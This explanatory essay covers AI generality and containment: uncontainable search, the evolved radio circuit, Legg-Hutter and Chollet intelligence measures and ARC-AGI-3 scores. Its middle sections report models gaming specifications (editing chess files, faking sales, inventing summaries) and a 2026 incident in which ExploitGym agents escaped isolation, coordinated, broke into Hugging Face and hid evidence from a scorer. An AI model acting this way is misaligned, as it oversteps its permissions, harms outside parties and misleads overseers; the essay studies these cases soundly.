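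*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a novice facing a powerful chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't do anything off the board, such as suddenly reaching out and upsetting it.

Whether the second condition holds depends on the event. Nobody has proved whether White can force a win from the opening position, so there is no known limit for a win by White. People who worry about safety mostly ask about events off the board, and for those the rules of chess are enough to establish the limit.

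Real-world noughts and crosses is a richer domain than chess or Go considered only as sets of rules, although Go has vastly more positions. The human brain is richer still, the Internet is richer than the brain, and the world as a whole is the richest. This ordering is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it explains why the number of possible positions is a poor guide to how much a system could surprise people.

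### Are almost all real-world domains rich?

Arbital claims that almost all real-world problems are in rich domains, or might be for all anyone knows, because most things in the world affect many other things. The list of ways to win at chess supports this, since each one uses a connection between the board and something else, such as the referee's bank account.

Not every connection is useful, however. Throwing a pebble on Earth changes the pebble's gravitational pull on the Moon, but Arbital concedes that even a very capable AI probably couldn't use this to control anything. The claim depends on how many connections a clever agent could exploit, and nobody has a way to count them.

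Since "almost all" and "might" are vague, the page also has a version for practical use. It applies to any superintelligence whose options are more complicated than those of a Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, a machine that only tells people whether a given statement follows from the standard axioms of set theory. People should assign every such superintelligence a probability of at least 1/3 of being cognitively uncontainable. (Some copies of the page have "13", evidently a fraction that has lost its bar.)

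This rule is much weaker than the claim it replaces. Someone who assigned a probability of exactly 1/3 to each superintelligence would expect people to be able to contain two out of three, which is hard to reconcile with "almost all" domains being rich. The rule covers only superintelligences, so it gives no probability for the robot driver or for today's AI agents. It is also hard to refute, since a single superintelligence would be consistent with the rule whether or not people could contain it.

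But even a 1/3 chance is very high for a safety engineer. Suppose a developer's plans assume that people can foresee the options of three such systems, and the chances are independent. The probability that the assumption holds for all three is at most (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%. The rule is most useful for placing the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they have found an exception, perhaps by severely restricting what a system can do.

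### Options that are open, represented or searched

A system can act in up to three different domains, depending on whether we count the options that are physically open to it, the options it can represent, or the options it searches. An option is physically open if the system's outputs or hardware could bring it about. The system can represent the options that its model of the world can describe, and it searches the options that it examines when deciding what to do.

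AlphaGo's machines used electricity and exchanged signals with other machines, so it had physical effects well beyond the Go board. But it could represent only positions and legal moves, and it searched a tiny share of those. By contrast, a language model behind a chat window can represent the option of the night-time telephone call, since it can describe the call if somebody asks about it. But it can't place the call, and it may never look for such tricks when asked to play Go.

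People can limit each set separately. They can cut a machine off from the Internet, leave a subject out of its training, or train it not to look for certain kinds of plan. But a system can search options that it does not represent, so limiting what it knows does not always limit what it finds, as an experiment with ten transistors shows.

### The circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. He wanted it to run at 25,000 cycles a second without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. A computer generated wiring plans for the transistors, scored each plan by testing it as a physical circuit, and recombined the better ones to make the next generation. It assembled each circuit in under a millisecond on a board of electronic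 switches.

Above a minimum frequency of 60 cycles a second, each circuit's score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_target is the desired frequency, and k is a constant. The fraction f_min / f_max compares the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample, and so rewards a steady output. Layzell rewarded strength even when the output was just noise. Randomly wired transistors hardly ever oscillate, and without that reward the search had nothing to build on.

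Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. The signals were steady enough to pass because the test lasted only about two milliseconds. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and one of the open switches gave the circuit the very high resistance that a receiver needs.

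The score depended on the output, not its source, so copying a signal from the air was as good as generating one, although Layzell hadn't intended this. Nothing in the process understood radio, and the computer had wiring plans and scores but no model of the laboratory. It could find an option it had no representation of because it tested each circuit in the physical world.

Bird and Layzell argue that this would be practically impossible in a simulation, because whoever writes the simulation decides beforehand which influences exist. Layzell simulated his working oscillators, including the stray electrical effects he expected in the real circuit, but the simulated versions didn't oscillate. In earlier experiments, some circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as part of their wiring, and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Other oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected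 a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

The radio is good evidence that an ordinary physical task can be rich even when the system doing the searching is very simple. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* makes a similar point about surprising algorithms in general, that a system less capable than a person may still surprise people by searching where they have difficulty looking. But the experiment is not evidence of planning, because the circuit depended on the computers in one room and couldn't have searched for another signal if somebody had switched them off. By contrast, a system that understood why a telephone call would tire one opponent could use the same idea against the next.

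### Language models in games they can't win

Language models know some things about phones, people and computers, so researchers have tested whether they use this knowledge to act outside a game. In 2025, Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, published a study in which models played chess from a losing position against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) outlines the results. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often edited the game's files instead of losing. The models that did this included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried it only after a hint that normal play wouldn't succeed.

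All of these models are several generations old, so the study is better evidence that such behaviour is possible than of how often current models do it. The design also forced the models to choose between playing honestly and reaching the goal. Editing a file is outside the domain of chess, but not far outside it, because the models had access to the files and computer files are a familiar subject for them.

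Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, tried something similar with noughts and crosses. His prompt described a board, numbered row by row, with squares 1 to 6 filled and X to move. O held 1, 3 and 5, and so threatened to complete both diagonals. The game can continue in only six ways. O wins four of them and the other two are draws, so X cannot win by legal moves. Malmqvist also described the game's files in the prompt and said that the player could edit them.

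Malmqvist then varied the instructions. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each model chose to edit a file.

| Instruction | o1 | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aim to win | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Do anything to succeed | 28 | 62 | 36 |
| Play as an "evil" agent that aims to win | 11 | 75 | 48 |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63 | 80 | 81 |
| Never consider a losing move | 3 | 0 | 0 |

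Under the last instruction, the models left the game in 51% to 66% of responses, which avoids losing without winning.

In every row of the table, the prompt mentioned editing a file, so the models could represent that option. The instructions changed only how often they chose it. A test with a single instruction could therefore place the same model in the domain of noughts and crosses or in the wider domain of the computer it runs on, depending on the instruction. But there were no real files, so Malmqvist measured the actions the models proposed in one reply. He also points out that describing the files and the editing command might have led the models to propose using them.

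Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, describe each of these as a single toy setting and offer eight settings of their own, five of which don't involve coding. Specification gaming means taking an action that scores well but that developers or users didn't intend. In one setting, a model short of its sales quota can record an invalid sale. In another, a model is asked to summarise an article, but the file is empty, and it can invent a summary. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest rate and the two Claude models had the lowest.

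Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, a form of training that rewards successful answers. The rate of specification gaming rose by between 32% and 170%. This suggests that the training increases models' tendency to take unintended routes, but it is weaker evidence about how wide a domain they act in. For example, a model records an invalid sale with the same tool it uses to record a valid one. The researchers chose shortcuts that don't require great ability so they could compare weak models with strong ones.

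### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, during an ordinary OpenAI evaluation of several models on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, an AI agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without Internet access. Many found ways to communicate with each other and get online, and some then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

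METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

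Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "was just completing a task", and the attack did grow out of the task. METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the program that would score their work, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Fortune also reported that the models may not have considered the work cheating. But METR's investigators later examined about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI, and found that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and still joined it.

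The agents cared about the scorer because many of them had impossible tasks. They had been told to get the flags by breaking into the software, but soon found another way to work them out. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym, though, and expected the scorer to check how they had got each flag. They therefore looked for ways to make a cheat look legitimate, and hoped that data at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting its flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the effort did not improve scores.

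METR's findings about motives are less certain than its account of events. The investigators had six days and relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They found it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they didn't have time to check its classification of motives carefully. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of their attempts to hide evidence were aimed at the automatic scorer.

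### Planning across domains or a badly bounded task

One could blame the Hugging Face incident on a badly designed test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI had turned off or left out many of the safeguards it applies to public models. OpenAI's training had also rewarded some earlier cheating.

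All of this helps to explain why the agents looked for another route and why they could take one, but not how they found it. Although the boundary had physical gaps, the instructions were clear. They told the agents to use only the specified weakness and said that other methods would fail. A chess program in the same position would have kept playing chess, because it can't represent a message board or another company's data.

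The evolved radio also exploited a gap its designer hadn't noticed, but only through blind trial and error. The agents linked a published paper to a guess about the scorer, that guess to records that might be at Hugging Face, and those records to a way to pass their own tests. They divided the work among themselves, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the others. This is planning across several bodies of knowledge, and it resembles the chain of reasoning behind the night-time telephone call.

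The agents stayed mostly within computing, the subject of their task, so the incident isn't evidence that they would have acted in unrelated fields such as finance. But they also considered acting through people. OpenAI describes one agent that suggested politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. It asked the others to agree or object, and the idea was rejected on the board as social engineering. AlphaGo could not have proposed or objected to such an email, because it could only play Go.

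Their planning had one important flaw, since the whole attack depended on a false belief about the scorer. A system can act in the real-world domain even if it does so poorly, and its mistakes can do harm in places that weren't part of its task.

If the bad task fully explained the behaviour, a better task should stop it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested part of this by letting models give up on a task or explicitly telling them not to exploit particular features of it. Both measures substantially reduced specification gaming, but neither eliminated it. The comparison isn't exact, because the forbidden action was readily available in their settings, while the agents at OpenAI had to do much more to reach Hugging Face.

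In a test closer to the incident itself, OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and general instructions that ChatGPT uses. The model's knowledge was the same, so most of the difference must come from what it looked for or was willing to do. Some agents in the original incident also read about the attack on the message board and declined to join, so a system that can represent an option, even a tempting one, won't necessarily take it.

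Working among hundreds of copies of itself also gave the agent options it wouldn't have had alone. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached by itself. Someone who had tested a single agent, with a solvable task and no message board, might reasonably have classified it as a system that looks for weaknesses in software.

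## Testing whether a system can learn new domains

If a system can learn, researchers can infer much less from its present domain about what it will be able to do later. For example, a developer might release a system after finding that it knows nothing about finance, and the system might then learn finance from documents its users give it. Researchers have therefore tried to directly measure the ability to learn.

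In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) argue that a system that must solve a problem at once relies mostly on experience, while one with unlimited time may need little intelligence, because it could try a vast number of solutions until one worked. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows, and offer a formula for it.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

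The formula is based on an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Each time the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to use the rewards to work out what to do.

In one of their examples, somebody repeatedly tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change its guess.

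The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
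- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on the computer that runs the program, so the formula assumes a particular one, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula fits these numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting is a substantial assumption because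 it favours agents that expect the world to be simple.

The formula does give higher scores to agents that learn quickly. In another of the 2007 examples, an agent can press "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever its action differs from its last one. The reward is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. An agent that starts alternating only in the fourth round has missed 7/8 of the total.

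Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score. It plays superbly in only one environment, chess, which has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that would be terrible at chess but can learn a little about almost anything. This program keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. It usually picks the action with the best record, but one time in ten it acts at random.

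Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that describes something. A practical test would have to use a sample of environments and an approximate measure of complexity. Legg and Hutter didn't know how well humans would do, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

### An invented case with three environments

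Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist gets the full reward in one and nothing in the other two, while a generalist gets half the reward in all three.

| Environment | Complexity K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |

The specialist scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. The generalist scores 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.4375, which is less than the score of a system that can do only one thing. A system can therefore score well on this sum without being broad. Deep Blue scores badly because chess is complicated, but a specialist in something very simple could score well.

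In the full formula, an agent needs good results in most simple environments to get a very high score, so such a score is good evidence of breadth. A comparison of two middling scores is much weaker evidence. The weights also fall quickly as environments become more complex. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe has about a millionth of the weight, so the score would hardly reflect skill in the complicated domains that worry alignment researchers most, such as engineering or human psychology.

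If the complexities are reversed, so that A has K = 3 and C has K = 1, the same specialist's score falls to 1/8 × 1 = 0.125. The same generalist still scores 0.4375 and now ranks higher.

### The choice of reference machine

Changing the reference machine can reverse the complexities in this way. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, much as an idea may take one word in one language and a sentence in another. The difference is limited because each machine can run a translator for the other's programs, which adds a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter say this gives some protection, but admit that the ranking of agents can still change. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine is simple. In the invented case, changing the complexities by at most two bits is enough to change the winner.

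Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that for any policy a computer can carry out, including "do nothing", some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Another brings the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier, close to zero. AIXI gets the highest possible score on the machine it was designed for, although no computer could run it.

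Such results depend on giving one peculiar environment nearly all the weight. For example, the agent's first action in that environment might permanently fix its reward, with one action bringing full reward and another bringing none. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, an agent that happens to start with the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the other scores below 0.001.

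Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their examples are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" that would rule them out. Requiring the machine to have a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is entirely subjective. The formula still gives a precise meaning to "a wide range of environments", but people have to decide which environments count most.

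Even with a fixed machine, a system can get a high score without learning. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could store a table of AIXI's actions up to the point where the remaining rewards hardly matter, and so score almost as well as AIXI. The table would be extremely large, and building it would require knowing what AIXI would do. Legg and Hutter had already written in 2007 that they would call a gigantic table of answers intelligent if it worked well in a huge range of environments.

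### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher, would give the table no credit, because all its skill came from whoever filled it in. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. The measure has to account for the system's priors (what it has built in at the start), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before, because a developer can get high skill at almost anything by supplying unlimited knowledge or practice.

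Chollet's formal definition of intelligence uses the mathematics of program length, as Legg and Hutter's does. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts it more simply, as the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the system needed. Suppose two programs each take an hour to reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, but one had already played ten million rounds of similar games and the other only a hundred. An ordinary test of skill would rate them equal, but Chollet would rate the second much higher.

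Legg and Hutter also value learning from little data, but they deliberately leave computing resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't make it more intelligent than the person. Universal intelligence measures how well a system does, wherever its ability came from. Chollet's measure is more useful to a developer who wants to know how a system will cope with something that nobody prepared it for.

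Chollet also grades generalisation by how unfamiliar the situation is:

- **None:** the system meets nothing new. A program that works through every game of noughts and crosses is an example.
- **Local:** it handles new cases of a familiar task, as an image classifier does with photographs it has never seen.
- **Broad:** it handles a wide category of tasks, including situations that its makers didn't foresee. A car that could drive itself anywhere would need this.
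- **Extreme:** it handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. His only examples are living things, above all humans.

A task can be new to a system but familiar to its developers, who might work out the solution themselves and build it in. Chollet's stricter standard, developer-aware generalisation, therefore requires the task to be new to both.

He wants to compare general AI with humans on tasks that need only the kind of basic knowledge people have, whereas Legg and Hutter try to cover every possible environment. His approach avoids the reference machine, but somebody has to choose the tasks. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficiency in learning is all that people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is one sign of it. Being one sign of it is enough for classifying systems by whether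 they can learn new domains.

### How ARC-AGI-3 tests learning

Chollet turned the definition into a series of tests called ARC-AGI. In the first two, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that changes the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

That protection weakened. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 while solving a puzzle. These are the benchmark's codes for those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark. The foundation believes that leading models trained on many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check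 the answers and train on the successful reasoning millions of times, after which the test measures a skill the model already has.

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and a way to select a square. The player must work out what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

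The games require only basic notions, such as that objects persist, things fall or bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. To check that two games differ enough, the designers ask whether one program that solves both could be no more than half as long as two separate solutions. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the designers deliberately made these different from the 25 public ones.

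Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it only if at least two of them completed every level without help. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people have solved each one, though an individual might fail many of them. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who finished it.

If the baseline is h actions and the AI takes a actions, its score for the level is (h/a)², with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An AI that matched the human baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%.

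### From 0.50% to 99.9%

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50%. Assuming five levels per game, as in the formula, a system would get about that score by matching people on the first level of four of the 55 games used for this ranking and failing everything else. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, but scores then rose quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation gives the later figures in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

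| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Because of the squaring, 30.16% could mean that a system finished every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as people, and 62.7% could mean about 1.3 times as many. Either score could also come from a quite different kind of learner, one that matched people on most levels and failed the hardest ones.

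ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows why a few early successes are weak evidence that a system has learned a new domain. In one game, Opus 4.7 misinterpreted a click as teleporting its character, but the first level was easy enough to pass despite the error, and Opus completed it in 37 actions. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus made a new mistake based on the first and never recovered. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, an arcade game about knocking out bricks with a ball.

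These failures are evidence against learning in those two models, but not in their successors. By September, the claim that leading models can't learn an unfamiliar game was hard to reconcile with most of Astra's score. It is less clear how far the improvement extends beyond such games. Models may have become better at learning in general, or their training may have included many similar games. Keeping the test games private prevents a developer from copying the answers, but not from training on thousands of imitations. The foundation tries to discount gains from special preparation, but it can't fully see how commercial models were built and trained.

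The score also leaves out part of Chollet's definition. It counts the actions a system takes within a game, which shows how much experience the system needs there, but it does not measure how much the system trained beforehand or how much it reasons between moves. The designers rely on the novelty of the games to make earlier training less useful. If earlier training still helps, a well-practised system could look like an efficient learner.

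*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a wider objection, that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. The games leave out language, specialist knowledge and anything that requires quick reactions. The ARC Prize Foundation itself defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a perfect score on 135 games wouldn't establish that. The foundation has said that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. Low scores on the test are good evidence that a system learns poorly in unfamiliar settings, while high scores are weaker evidence that it would learn well in all of them. (Tests that cover a wide range of abilities have the opposite weakness, since they can reward knowledge that a system already has.)

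### Classifying the model or the whole system

Astra's two scores come from the same day, so the difference between them isn't an improvement in the model. The foundation uses the Standard harness for every developer's models so that their scores can be compared. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use OpenAI's features for managing context, the record of earlier turns available to the model. The Next Web (2026) titled its report "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model". OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, which is true only of the second score.

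That headline goes too far, because a harness can't play the games without a capable model. But a harness can contain a great deal of human intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an early trial in which researchers studied three of the public games, built harnesses, and then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The harness contained a strategy that happened to suit the first game, so the high score mostly reflected what its designers had learned.

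This is why the foundation planned to keep harnesses out of its official ranking. It argued that a future AGI wouldn't need people to prepare it for each new task. In the self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) makes the related complaint that adapting a model through prompts or further training still requires a person to choose the prompt or the training settings.

But the line between model and harness isn't fixed. Step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers wrapped around GPT-3. OpenAI later developed the idea internally and sold it as part of a model, o1. Under a rule that excluded every harness, the same technique would have counted as outside help at first and as the model's own ability a few years later.

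A better test is whether people have to adapt the harness when the task changes. If it works unchanged in domains that its designers never considered, it is reasonable to treat it as part of the learner, as one would treat a person's habit of taking notes. If people have to rewrite it for every domain, they are doing some of the learning. By this test, the 99.9% would be credited to Astra as a system if OpenAI's context features also help with unrelated work. The score can't show whether they do, so someone would have to try the same setup, without changes, on something quite different.

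Both scores are useful for safety purposes. The Standard score is better for comparing models, while the higher score shows what people can already get from this model with the right software. A developer who relied only on the Standard score would underestimate what the system could learn after release.

### What no free lunch rules out

Some critics say that no system could be a general learner because of the "no free lunch" theorems associated with the mathematician David Wolpert. According to these theorems, all learning methods have the same average performance on cases they haven't seen if every possible problem counts equally.

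For example, suppose a learner is tested on all eight sequences of three binary digits, seeing the first two digits of each and guessing the third. After 1, 1, the next digit is 1 in one sequence and 0 in another, so either guess is right once and wrong once. The same is true of the other three beginnings, so every method gets exactly four of the eight sequences right. A method that predicts that patterns will continue does no better than one that predicts they will break.

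The theorems rule out a learner that is better than others whatever the world is like. To learn anything, a system has to assume something about which patterns are likely. But the theorems don't show that all learners do equally well in the actual world, which has regularities. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to universal intelligence, because their formula doesn't weight all environments equally. If simple sequences are more likely, 1, 1, 1 should be more common than 1, 1, 0, and a learner that expects patterns to continue will do better. This is a good reply, but the learner's advantage comes entirely from the assumption that simple sequences are more likely.

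The small program that reverses one hash by printing a stored string also beats every general learner at its task, but this success adds little to its score on either measure of learning. Suppose the published code is 256 random-looking bits. Any description of that environment has to include the code, so on an ordinary reference machine it takes about 256 bits or more. The environment's weight is therefore at most around 2^(−256), a number with 77 zeros after the decimal point, and the program gains almost nothing in universal intelligence. By Chollet's measure it gains nothing, because somebody gave it the answer and it never acquired the skill.

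A specialist can beat a general learner in its own domain because it doesn't have to spend time learning. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about Earth. Google's driving system would do much better on the road but worse in environments unrelated to driving.

### Is generality always relative to a set of tasks?

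In *The Relativity of AGI*, a January preprint, Majumdar (2026) argues that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies four things: a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a performance measure, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. He lists nine conditions an AGI would have to meet relative to these, including breadth, learning within a task, and transfer between tasks.

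Majumdar's main claim is sound, and it also applies to universal intelligence, because Legg and Hutter's weights are a distribution over environments and the choice of reference machine determines that distribution. But some of his theorems prove less than they seem to. He shows that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution and fail under another by picking a task it does well and one it does badly, then putting all the probability on each in turn. The first distribution contains only one task, so a chess program could meet the condition for breadth by playing chess. The proof doesn't show that switching between reasonable distributions would change whether an agent counts as an AGI.

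Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can make an AGI fail. But his proof requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. Suppose the definition lets an agent fail 5% of tasks, and it actually fails 2%. Moving 1% of the probability onto tasks it can't do raises its failure rate to at most 3%, so it still passes. A very small change can make an agent fail the definition only if its failure rate is already close to the limit.

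Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. In the invented case, an agent that scored 0.6 in every environment would beat the generalist under any weighting, because it does better everywhere. But no agent does better than another in every possible environment. Leike and Hutter prove that for any two agents that behave differently, someone can construct an environment that rewards the first and punishes the second when their behavior diverges. A claim that one system is simply more general than another is therefore always about some narrower set of tasks.

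This doesn't make the claim arbitrary. Humans learn better than chimpanzees on almost any list of tasks people have reason to care about, even though someone could invent environments that favour the chimpanzee. Whether that makes humans general in some deeper sense is a separate dispute. For alignment, the list should include the kinds of learning that create the risks, such as finding out how an unfamiliar computer network works, what an operator will notice, and who can switch the system off. ARC-AGI-3 tests none of these directly, but a system that can work out the unstated goal of an unfamiliar game has some of the abilities they require.

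## Scoring the range of a system's abilities

A system that learns unfamiliar games quickly may be able to do little else, so a test of learning can't replace a test of what a system can already do. Scoring the range of a system's abilities requires choosing the tasks, the people to compare the system with, and a way to combine the results. Any of these choices can change the verdict, even among people who agree about what the system did. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses several kinds of definition to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on performance. One researcher chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this result is only an illustration, but published scores show the same problem.

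### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a grid called Levels of AGI in a Google DeepMind paper. The grid has five levels of depth, plus a level 0 for ordinary software, but only two values for breadth, narrow and general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Compared with people | Narrow examples | General examples |
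|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
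| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

Morris and colleagues made these ratings in 2023 and call them approximate. Their September 2025 revision renamed level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but still lists the chatbots of 2023. An empty cell therefore does not mean that no 2026 model belongs there.

AlphaFold has the greatest depth but very little breadth. It performs one task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and Morris and colleagues judge that it does this better than the world's top scientists. It can't explain its predictions in words, which even the weakest chatbot in the table could attempt.

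The chatbots had the opposite profile. They were competent at short essays and simple coding, but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. A system's general rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so they received level 1. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, similarly writes that the original ChatGPT was not human-level in most ways but was "clearly 'general'" in a way that AI had not been before language models (Toner, 2026).

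A system's level depends heavily on what "most" means. Suppose a system reaches the Expert level on seven of a benchmark's ten tasks but can't do the other three at all. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but it doesn't even reach level 1 if "most" means at least nine out of ten. Morris and colleagues expect the right percentage to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They don't set a figure, choose the tasks or offer a benchmark, so two people can apply the grid to the same system and assign it different levels.

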